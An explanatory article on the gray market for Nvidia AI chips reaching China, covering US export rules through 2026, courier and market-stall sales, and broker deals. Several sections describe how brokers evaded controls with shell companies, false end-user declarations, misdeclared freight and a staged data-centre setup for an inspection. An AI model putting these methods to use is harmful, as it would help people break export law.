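# The gray market for advanced AI chips: brokers, escrow payments and the move from single chips to complete servers

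## The export rules, the hardware and the supply chain

The gray market for advanced AI chips is the trade in genuine graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's, outside the maker's authorised channels. GPUs are the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models. Most of the known trade goes to China. The United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips there since October 2022, and brokers, shell companies and resellers supply buyers without one. Known cases range from a student who had six chips in 2023 to an alleged diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the total through 2025 at the equivalent of several hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with a wide margin of error in both directions. Much of the evidence comes from US indictments, which are allegations until a defendant pleads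 guilty or a court convicts.

The rules changed repeatedly while the trade grew, so whether a sale broke US law depends on its date as well as on the chip and the buyer.

### The US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The rule classed a chip as advanced if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The company then made versions with slower links between chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, which needed no licence.

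BIS closed that gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the data-exchange test, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence as well. From the same date exporters needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company's data centre stood somewhere else. (The same goes for Macau and for other countries under a US arms embargo, but China is the one that matters here.)

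Some exporters later doubted whether this second requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed a year later that the requirement for Chinese companies abroad predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

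Meanwhile Nvidia had designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less computing power. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it too. Shipments stopped until July, when the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

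The next opening was larger because it covered the H200, a full-strength chip. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's calculating speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 is below both limits, while the newer B200 is above both.

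The easier review came with many conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment before it leaves. The application must also list remote users in China and a few other countries. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, a limit that matters especially for the gray market. Shipments to China from a third country, and transfers between holders inside China, stayed under the presumption of denial.

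Licensed sales to China started slowly, then rose and stopped within months. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter, and that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced in mid-November that shipments had ended. Nvidia made that decision itself, while the licensing policy was still in place.

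The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the regulation, sets out two new licence requirements that bear directly on this trade:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.
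- Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, roughly what 760 H100s supply.

The regulation describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Before 19 November, a shipment to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent ordinarily needed no licence. The prosecuted cases date from that period, which partly explains why so many of them involve shipments through Southeast Asia.

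### China's own limits

A lawful import needed Chinese as well as American approval. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington reopened sales of the chip in July 2025. China did something similar with the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Chinese authorities had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent one application at a time. Each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, and most of them had to stay outside the mainland. That condition fits poorly with the US policy of January 2026, which gives easier review to users located in China or Macau but keeps the presumption of denial for a Chinese company's foreign sites.

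According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), China was refusing most H200 deliveries by the time Nvidia stopped shipping. The article cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise's explanation that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. If that is right, a looser American policy would not by itself end the gray market, because Chinese companies may want Nvidia chips that their government would prefer they not import. The newest of those chips have never been realistically available under license.

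### Chips, servers and racks

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, belongs to its Ampere generation of chips. The Hopper generation followed in 2022 with the H100. The H200 of 2024 is the same processor with more and faster memory, and the H20 is a less powerful Hopper chip made for the Chinese market. Blackwell chips began reaching customers around the end of 2024 with the B200, followed by the B300 in 2025. The GB200 belongs to the same generation and combines two Blackwell GPUs with one of Nvidia's Grace central processors. A newer generation, Vera Rubin, has since gone on sale.

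Chip generations differ so much in computing power that a simple count can be misleading. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. In its tables, 400 A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third of an H100 each. Its figures for mixed shipments imply that a B200 equals about two and a half H100s. An H200 counts as one H100 because the measure excludes memory.

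The physical unit of sale matters as much as the chip. The smallest unit is a loose GPU card, and several fit in a suitcase. An H100 card weighs a little over a kilogram and has no fan, so it depends on the airflow of the computer it plugs into.

An eight-GPU server is a single computer with eight GPUs on a shared board, connected by links far faster than an ordinary expansion slot allows. It produces about as much heat as several domestic ovens, which the room's cooling must remove. It is too heavy for one person to lift, but it fits in a crate and travels as normal freight. Some press reports call it a "rack", a word also used for much larger systems. The B200 comes only on these boards or in larger systems, not as a loose card, which is one reason big deals moved to complete servers.

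A rack-scale system is a full cabinet that the maker sells as a single machine. *SuperServer srs-gb200-nvl72*, a product sheet from Supermicro, which builds Nvidia's chips into computers, lists 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors in a cabinet 2.2 metres high. The cabinet needs liquid cooling, so a buyer has to prepare the building as well as find the hardware.

| Unit | GPUs | Weight | Power | Cooling |
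|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose card (H100) | 1 | a little over 1 kg | up to 350 W | airflow of the host computer |
| Eight-GPU server (Nvidia's DGX H100) | 8 | about 130 kg | up to 10.2 kW | air, with built-in fans |
| Rack-scale system (GB200 NVL72) | 72 | nearly 2 tonnes | 132 kW | liquid |

The weight in the last row comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who cited it in May 2025 as a reason to doubt that the company's best products were leaking to China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recalls his remark that nobody could slip such a system into a backpack. That is true, but weight matters little when systems are shipped as freight under false papers. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

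### A lawful sale, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia ordered H100 servers in 2024. Nvidia designs the GPUs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Nvidia sells boards of eight GPUs to a server maker such as Super Micro (Supermicro) or Dell, which builds the servers and sells them directly or through a distributor. The distributor may sell to a local reseller, which sells to the cloud company. The cloud company is the end user because it would operate the hardware, perhaps for its own customers.

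The exporter must identify the end user and determine whether the sale needs a licence. In 2024 that depended on the destination and on where the end user's ultimate parent was headquartered. The exporter must also consider whether the buyer intends to send the servers on to China. US rules attach liability to "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. A seller's wilful avoidance of the facts counts as evidence of that awareness. A seller who notices that a buyer has no data centre for the servers it ordered therefore risks liability by ignoring this.

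If the cloud company sells the servers after delivery or moves them across a border, it becomes the exporter or transferor and needs a licence wherever the rules require one.

Each company knows its direct buyer fairly well and knows later buyers mostly from documents. Nvidia may have dealt with the server maker for years but have only a name for the company in Malaysia. The reseller may have met that company's director but has no easy way to find out who is paying. A pass-through company buys as the declared end user and sends the goods on to somebody else. It needs to satisfy only the seller nearest to it, and everyone further up the chain relies on the same false statement. In 2024 no official reviewed such an order beforehand, because a sale to Malaysia with a non-Chinese end user required no licence. Huang described the supply chain to the senators as "complicated and vast", with leaks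 along the path.

An application for a license to sell H200s to China has to describe the recipient's physical security and how the recipient screens its own customers. Oddly, this means an openly Chinese buyer faced closer scrutiny than an unknown Malaysian company.

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas focuses on the start of the supply chain, proposing that the US government certify distributors to secure the first sale. At the other end of the chain, Nvidia will require firms that rent out computing power to verify the identity and location of the people who use its advanced chips, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

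### What counts as smuggling

Press reports often use "gray market" and "smuggling" interchangeably. A gray-market sale is a sale of genuine goods outside the maker's authorised channels, and it can be legal, as when one American company sells surplus H100s to another. Smuggling means taking goods across a border in breach of the law, whether by hiding or misdescribing them. Diversion means sending goods to a destination or user other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. It can happen within one country, as when a server stays in its declared country but goes to an undeclared user. Transshipment is the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their destination. It is a major business for ports such as Singapore's, and it becomes unlawful when someone uses it to evade a control.

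When a trader in Shenzhen sells an H100 to a local start-up, the sale belongs to the gray market but is legal under Chinese law, since Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. US rules also cover transfers inside a foreign country, so the trader needs a US licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The United States has few means of enforcing this in Shenzhen. Any smuggling happened earlier, when the chip entered the country. Because sellers need not hide from Chinese police, they can advertise, which helps researchers and has allowed journalists to find and count them.

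When a company in Malaysia sends a server to China without a licence, American lawyers call it a re-export. This breaks US rules even for an H200 server, because the easier review covers only exports from the United States. Whether the original sale to Malaysia was also unlawful depends on what the parties knew and declared at the time. If the buyer named itself as end user while planning to ship the server to China, the diversion began with that sale. If it ran the server for two years and then sold it, only the later shipment is unlawful. Prosecutors therefore spend much of their effort on messages and documents from before the original sale. A server that only changes ships in Malaysia on its way to a licensed recipient is lawful transshipment, although it would look much the same at the dock.

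The third case is a Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre. No hardware goes to China, so this is not smuggling, and for years it did not count as an export either. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's alert, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. As a result, from November 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to receive H100s but could generally rent them from a Malaysian owner without one.

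The rule of November 2026 narrows the difference but does not remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent remote computing in third countries from circumventing the limits on shipments. Small-scale renting, below 12 million TPP, remains outside the new requirement. Data centres that already provide more than that to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Because the rule counts linked sites together, operators can calculate their totals in different ways. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

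Renting also makes evidence of smuggling harder to interpret. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, which require a licence for shipment to China. But the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens suggests in the same article that the training may have happened in data centres outside China, in which case the models are not proof that the chips entered the country.

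## Couriers and market stalls: small shipments up to 2024

Before brokers sold servers by the hundred, restricted chips reached China a few at a time. *Underground Network*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024, describes the best-known case. In the autumn of 2023, a contact from college asked a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore to carry six advanced Nvidia chips on his flight home for a holiday. Each was roughly the size of a Nintendo Switch. He packed them with his clothes and shoes, got through the airport without trouble, and received $100 per chip after he arrived.

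The Journal does not name the chip model. Epoch AI lists the six chips as A100s in one table and H100s in another, but gives their combined computing power as 1.9 H100-equivalents in both, which fits A100s.

Trade lawyers told the Journal that the student had broken no law in Singapore, which did not restrict exports of these chips. US rules did require a licence to take an A100 from Singapore to China, but American officials had no obvious way to enforce that requirement against a passenger flying between two Asian countries. The student said he was willing to do it again.

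### The broker behind the shipment

The chips came from a broker in Singapore known as "Brother Jiang", who told the Journal that he had worked in cloud computing and chips for more than a decade. He obtained chips and servers through contacts at distributors and system integrators (companies that assemble computers for customers) in Southeast Asia. Once a client had placed an order, he helped arrange the transport. Sometimes he found a traveller to carry the goods in a suitcase, though this was a small part of his business. For ordinary freight, he helped prepare the customs documents and dealt with the shipping companies.

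His clients included AI companies, research institutions and other resellers. Some bought through companies set up in Singapore, Malaysia, Vietnam or Taiwan. Small shipments therefore involved foreign buyers, contacts inside the supply chain and help with paperwork well before the largest cases came to light.

Jiang deliberately kept his orders small. "We don't do big orders. That would be too conspicuous," he said. How he found his supply helps explain why. Industry participants told the Journal that server makers often order more chips than they need, in case demand jumps or production runs into trouble. A few dozen chips can probably leave that surplus without anyone further up the supply chain noticing. A buyer who wants thousands has to approach Nvidia or a server maker directly, and Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected those sellers to vet each buyer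 more strictly.

Freight could carry more chips than luggage without attracting much more attention. In March 2024 a merchant in Shenzhen received 20 Nvidia GPUs from Singapore and another 40 from an exporter in Taiwan. The customs filings did not specify the model, but the merchant told the Journal that the chips were A100s. This makes the trade hard to measure from customs records, since an entry for 40 unspecified Nvidia GPUs could equally describe gaming cards.

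### Selling in Shenzhen and online

The chips ended up in an open market, because selling them is legal in China. Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023) describes an early version of this market. In June 2023 its reporters visited SEG Plaza, a skyscraper in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district with ten floors of small shops. No shop advertised AI chips, but two vendors offered A100s to people who asked discreetly. The vendors wanted $20,000 per chip, about double the usual price, and had only small numbers.

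Reuters interviewed ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. All of them could get A100s, but only one could get H100s, which had gone on sale that March. The vendors' chips came from the surplus stock of large American buyers and from imports through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore.

Their customers were small too. A Hong Kong start-up called Pantheon Lab was looking for two to four A100s to run its models, and sellers had told it to expect no warranty or support. An economics department at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had already bought four for research. A handful of chips is enough for such work, whereas the research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s.

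A year later, sellers were much less discreet. The Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and contacted 25 of them. Many of the sellers it verified said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. Most took advance orders and promised delivery within weeks. They advertised in industry chat groups, in online directories of electronics suppliers and on shopping sites such as Alibaba's Taobao, and many also had shops in Shenzhen or Beijing. The H100 was now commonly sold, and some sellers offered complete eight-GPU servers for about $300,000 and up. A few offered their own three-year guarantee, with repairs and replacements handled without Nvidia.

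In a separate count that August, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them, according to Epoch AI. *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, the Times article by Swanson and Fu, describes a market in Shenzhen where electronics stalls stretch for half a mile. One vendor there offered delivery in two weeks. Another said that companies came to him for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and a third described a $103 million shipment of servers.

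The two counts can't be added together because the same shops may appear in both. There may also be fewer supply lines than shops, since several shops may offer the same stock and some may have none. The Journal warned that sellers could be advertising chips they did not have, or refurbished older ones, a fraud that vendors had told Reuters in 2023 was already common. Still, the Journal confirmed purchases with Chinese buyers and saw transaction records, so at least part of the market was real.

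By the end of 2024, complete servers had become a large part of what sellers advertised. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, searched three Chinese platforms and found 132 listings for restricted hardware, of which 75 were for loose cards and 57 for servers. Server sellers who gave their stock reported an average of about 1,200 GPUs, three times the average for card sellers. Grunewald and Fist consider these self-reported stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

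### How much couriers could supply

In mid-2024, Chinese resellers typically asked $22,500 for an A100 and $32,400 for an H100, according to the Journal. The student's fee of $100 per chip was 0.4 per cent of the A100's price and 0.3 per cent of the H100's. He was flying home anyway, so nobody had to buy him a ticket. A $600 return fare would have added another $100 per chip, for a total still below 1 per cent of the A100's price.

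Almost all of the markup therefore went to other people or covered other costs. The Journal put the usual price of an A100 at roughly $10,000, about $12,500 less than the price in China.

Couriers need many trips to move a large order. At six chips a trip, 2,000 chips take 334 trips. The fees would be only $200,000, for goods worth $45 million at the A100 price, but at one trip a day the deliveries would take eleven months. The risk of a seizure also grows with each trip. If customs officers stopped one trip in a hundred, the chance that all 334 got through would be about 3.5 per cent. The smuggler would lose only six chips in a single seizure, but the courier might tell the authorities who supplied the chips.

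Even the open market probably needed more chips than couriers could carry in their luggage. If 25 sellers each sold two dozen chips a month, they would sell 7,200 a year, which would take more than three courier trips a day. If the sellers' statements were even roughly true, most of the supply in 2024 must have come by freight.

Couriers can carry only loose cards. These suit a university department, but a company that wants to train a large model needs complete servers. An order of 2,000 chips would fill 250 eight-GPU servers. Grunewald and Aird calculated that an Airbus A380 could carry about 550 such servers by weight, so the order would use less than half of one aircraft's payload.

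### The 2023 forecast

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald tried to estimate how large the smuggling trade could become. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, in October 2023. Their best guess was that hundreds of restricted chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. They thought independent entrepreneurs, rather than networks backed by the Chinese state, were behind most of the smuggling.

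They forecast that in later years, buyers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if those buyers set out to smuggle on a large scale. Results from the simulations behind this forecast ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

Grunewald and Aird had set out the reasoning earlier that month, in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They compared two ways to smuggle at scale in 2025:

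- Many shell companies place small orders with distributors, each buying around 100 GPUs a year. The central estimate was 1,500 chips in total, at an extra cost of 25 per cent per chip.
- A few cloud companies, which do rent out some computing power but exist mainly as fronts, buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers. With about two fronts that each bought 8,000 GPUs a year and sent 80 per cent of them to China, the central estimate was 14,000 chips, at an extra cost of about 3 per cent.

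These figures all had very wide ranges, but the difference in cost is a good reason to expect large orders. A front company costs money to set up whether it buys a hundred chips or several thousand, so the cost per chip falls as the order grows. Jiang's caution made sense because he sold chips by the dozen, but a buyer who needed thousands had good reason to accept the greater attention.

According to Epoch AI, 2024 reporting bore out the forecast of larger smuggling efforts, but the forecast quantity was probably much too low. Grunewald and Fist recall giving a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their later estimate for that year has a median of about 140,000, roughly eleven times as many.

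That comparison is less solid than it looks, because the later figure is also a modeled estimate, extrapolated from press reports, and its range starts at about 10,000. The original simulations covered such a wide range that almost any outcome would have fallen inside it. Reuters could not estimate the volume in 2023. The cases that journalists reported involved tens of chips at a time, which is compatible with the guess of hundreds of chips that year but does not confirm it.

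The forecast of 12,500 smuggled chips a year was for what a determined effort might achieve, but others quoted it without that condition. In July 2024 the Journal gave it as an estimate of the chips smuggled each year, next to the more than 2.6 million A100s, H100s and slower versions that Nvidia had sold worldwide in 2023. Readers could easily have concluded that smugglers handled about half a per cent of the supply, though nobody had measured the actual trade.

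CNAS also considered some smuggling tolerable, ideally no more than tens or hundreds of chips a year, which is well below what a single leading AI lab needs. By that standard, the export controls would have counted as a success if the only smugglers had been students carrying chips in suitcases.

### Small purchases since 2024

Small orders continued alongside the large ones. Chinese universities and state institutes publish many of their purchases, which makes them the easiest buyers to follow. For the New York Times investigation, C4ADS (2024), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* covers a Reuters review of tenders in which ten Chinese entities acquired such chips inside servers. The tenders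 ranged from about $10,000 to $259,000.

Newer records show the same pattern. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examines contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and finds that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. Many of the chips were part of large contracts for a wide range of products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals. In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, obtained four A100s for a communications management platform. Its supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

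Ten trips like the student's would have been enough to carry all 56 chips, although a procurement contract does not show how or when a chip entered the country. The true number of chips is almost certainly higher, because the C4ADS (2026) analysis covers only about six months and counts only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

Some of these chips may not have been smuggled. Nvidia could sell the A100 to China freely until the autumn of 2022, and resellers may still have old stock. Reuters could not rule this out for the tenders it reviewed in 2024. The A100s bought by two universities known for military research may also be old stock. Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Beihang University announced the purchase of a workstation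 with four in March 2026, according to the Reuters report *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* (2026).

H100s are better evidence of gray-market purchases than A100s, because Nvidia never officially shipped H100s to China. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for both models between November 2025 and May 2026.

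Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Chinese universities and laboratories with military links had sought the newer H200, in many cases a single eight-GPU server. Such a purchase would be hard to catch with checks aimed at large orders. When CNAS proposed random inspections of exported chips in 2023, it suggested that the government could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as that part of the market stayed small.

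## A 300-server order through a Malaysian shell company

Several months before August 2024, an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. No authorised distributor could lawfully sell the company these servers, so it went to a broker in Malaysia who gave his name only as William. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024), published in the technology publication The Information, describes the order largely from William's account.

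The order came to 2,400 chips, at $400,000 a server or $50,000 a chip. The price per chip includes a share of the server's other parts, such as its processors, memory and network cards. Sellers in China were advertising eight-GPU servers from about $300,000 around that time, so the company paid about a third more than the lowest prices. William's services may explain part of the difference, and few of those sellers could probably have supplied 300 servers at once.

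Liu does not explain why an appliance maker wanted 2,400 H100s, and the company may have been buying for somebody else. William said he sometimes never spoke to the actual customers, even after orders worth millions of dollars. Purchasing rules barred his state-owned clients from using illicit sellers, so they bought through government-approved suppliers. The Information viewed procurement documents in which some purchases were recorded under the names of employees of China's largest listed technology companies instead of the companies' names.

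Many Chinese technology companies at first avoided smuggled chips because they feared damaging their relationship with Nvidia. When the US tightened its rules in late 2023, Nvidia cancelled many Chinese orders. Customers had to place new orders for weaker chips such as the H20 and wait several months, and some bought banned chips instead.

### What William had to arrange

An order for 300 servers needed a buyer that a supplier would accept, unlike a parcel carried by a courier. William had the Chinese company set up a shell company in Malaysia, with a website and company email addresses. The shell company had to hide its owner as well as the servers' destination, because a Chinese-owned buyer needed a US licence even in Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist note that anyone can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, but investigators may need years to expose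 one.

The supplier then needed to know who would use the servers and where. Liu does not describe the end-user statements for this order, but they presumably named the Malaysian company. The eight brokers Liu interviewed said some distributors were lax about checking buyers. Brokers sometimes bought directly from Dell or Supermicro, but often had to buy from smaller distributors to get the quantity they wanted.

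Somebody also had to get $120 million to the supplier, and Liu does not describe how. A transfer directly from the appliance company would have revealed the real buyer, and a payment from the shell company would have raised questions about how a new business had so much money.

If each server weighed about 130 kg, like Nvidia's own eight-GPU model, the 300 servers weighed about 39 tonnes without packaging. They travelled to Malaysia, then to Hong Kong and on to mainland China, so the shipment had to clear customs at least three times. William said the servers reached China within weeks. By August 2024 he was also helping clients set up shell companies in Australia.

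### The inspection in Johor Bahru

According to William, the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Liu's article does not give the order size that requires one. It describes the purpose as ensuring that the customer had installed the expensive equipment properly, which is different from checking for smuggling.

The order's size also made it harder to keep Nvidia out of the transaction. Grunewald and Fist point out that large orders often involve a negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia. The 2023 forecasts were that orders this large would be vetted more strictly, and this buyer did get a visit.

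William prepared for Nvidia's inspection by renting spare data-centre space in Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city on the border with Singapore, and having the servers installed and switched on. Running all 300 at full load would take about 3 megawatts, plus cooling, so he needed a real data centre. Nvidia's inspectors checked the servers, and shortly afterwards the servers went to China through Hong Kong.

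An inspection like this can show that the servers are running at the declared address on that day. If the inspectors compare serial numbers with the sales records, they can confirm that these are the servers the supplier sold. They cannot tell from the hardware who owns the company, who paid, or where the servers will be a month later. The lease and a list of the company's planned customers would have been more useful, because a business that intends to operate 300 servers needs space for years. The visit may have helped William, since it left Nvidia with a record of a large order that had passed inspection.

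Passing the inspection was also cheap compared with the order. If renting the space and installing and removing the servers had cost $1 million, that would have added less than 1 per cent to the price.

Sources disagree about how much smuggling Nvidia wanted to find. Gregory Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Liu that Nvidia gained more from a smuggled sale than from no sale, as long as it did not do the smuggling itself. Nvidia replied that gray-market resales "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Allen's argument is weaker if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to somebody else. Grunewald and Fist think it could have, because American demand was so strong.

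### Mike's warehouse and the $103 million shipment

A Hong Kong businessman called Mike handled twice as many servers. When The Information visited in May 2024, his warehouse near the mainland border held 600 Dell and Supermicro servers with 4,800 H100s. He had bought them through shell companies in countries the US rules did not restrict, then shipped them to Hong Kong. Mike credited his supply to "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives at server makers and distributors. Dell and Supermicro told The Information that they followed US export rules and acted when they learned of violations.

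Mike sold stock worth about $180 million to Chinese buyers for about $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent, presumably before paying for freight, storage and the shell companies. Unlike William, who arranged a purchase for a particular customer, Mike appears to have bought the servers himself and resold them. If so, he stood to lose far more from a seizure.

A business owner in Shenzhen described the last leg of a similar trade to Swanson and Fu for their New York Times investigation. He said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed them photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the delivery, in April 2024, for $103 million.

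| Deal | Servers | Chips | Total | Per server | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William's order | 300 | 2,400 | $120 million | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Mike's stock, value before resale | 600 | 4,800 | $180 million | $300,000 | $37,500 |
| Mike's stock, sale price in China | 600 | 4,800 | $230 million | $383,000 | $47,900 |
| Shipment to the mainland | about 250, at eight chips each | just over 2,000 | $103 million | about $410,000 | about $51,000 |

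The three prices paid for delivery to Chinese buyers are within 8 per cent of each other. This makes the accounts more believable, although a broker who invented a deal would also know the going rate.

The three deals total about 9,200 chips, but the real number could be lower because the deals may overlap. All three routes ran through Hong Kong in roughly the same months, and a dealer like Mike could have supplied the Shenzhen man.

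Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made a profit of about $140 million from three cases reported by the Times and The Information, evidently these three. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. Mike's figures account for only $50 million of the profit, so the estimate implies a markup of nearly 70 per cent on the other two deals. This makes the comparison with the BIS budget less precise than it looks, though Mike's $50 million alone is nearly as large as that budget.

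### How far to trust the brokers

Several later publications repeat the story of the $120 million order, but they are not independent evidence for it. Grunewald and Fist use it as a case study and Epoch AI lists it in its tables, and both take it from Liu's article.

Liu spoke to eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees, people at Nvidia's suppliers and distributors, Commerce Department staff and export researchers. The Information also viewed procurement documents, and a Shanghai broker called Andy, who supplies government buyers, shared some of his business records. These documents helped to show who was buying, but the article does not say that any document, or anyone at Nvidia, confirmed William's order or the visit to Johor Bahru. Because the article gives only his first name, William would have risked little by exaggerating, and a reputation for large deals could have brought him clients.

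The evidence for Mike's stock is stronger because The Information visited the warehouse, but the prices probably come from Mike. The Shenzhen seller's message and photographs are also better evidence than an interview alone, although he chose what to show.

Other records confirm that deals of this size happened. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia cloud partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for 308 servers, 276 from Supermicro and 32 from Dell. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold them to its own subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025 for $92 million. That is about $299,000 a server, a quarter less than William's price, but the sale came a year later and was between companies in the same group. The invoices don't show which chips the servers held or where Sharetronic got them, but every chip they could have held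 was under US export controls at the time.

Trade records suggest a much smaller market. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one of William's servers. But Mike said he declared his servers as other goods, and a search for Nvidia GPUs in customs data would not find them.

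Epoch AI includes all three deals in its list of alleged diversions, but discounts the total because it assumes such reports are about 80 per cent accurate. The three deals make up roughly 6 per cent of the chips on the list, so the overall estimate would barely change even if William made up his order.

### Allen's testimony and the copied serial numbers

Some retellings go further than the original reporting. In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House science subcommittee in April 2025, Allen said that The Information had interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks, and that each had provided evidence of completed transactions worth more than $100 million.

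The August 2024 article supports a weaker claim. It reports interviews with eight smugglers and says that small Asian firms often took in more than $100 million from a single order. It does not say that the eight belonged to separate networks or that each provided evidence of such a deal. It gives figures for only two of them, William and Mike, and Mike's $230 million came from more than one buyer. Allen may have known more than Liu published, since his industry sources had told him that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. But the published evidence does not support multiplying eight networks by $100 million to get a minimum size for the trade.

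Allen also quoted a second investigation by The Information, from December 2024. By then the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to look into how its products had reached China. Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to The Edge Malaysia. Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up* reports that the checks were meant to verify that customers still had their servers. A later check of this kind could have exposed William's order, because his servers left Johor Bahru soon after the inspection.

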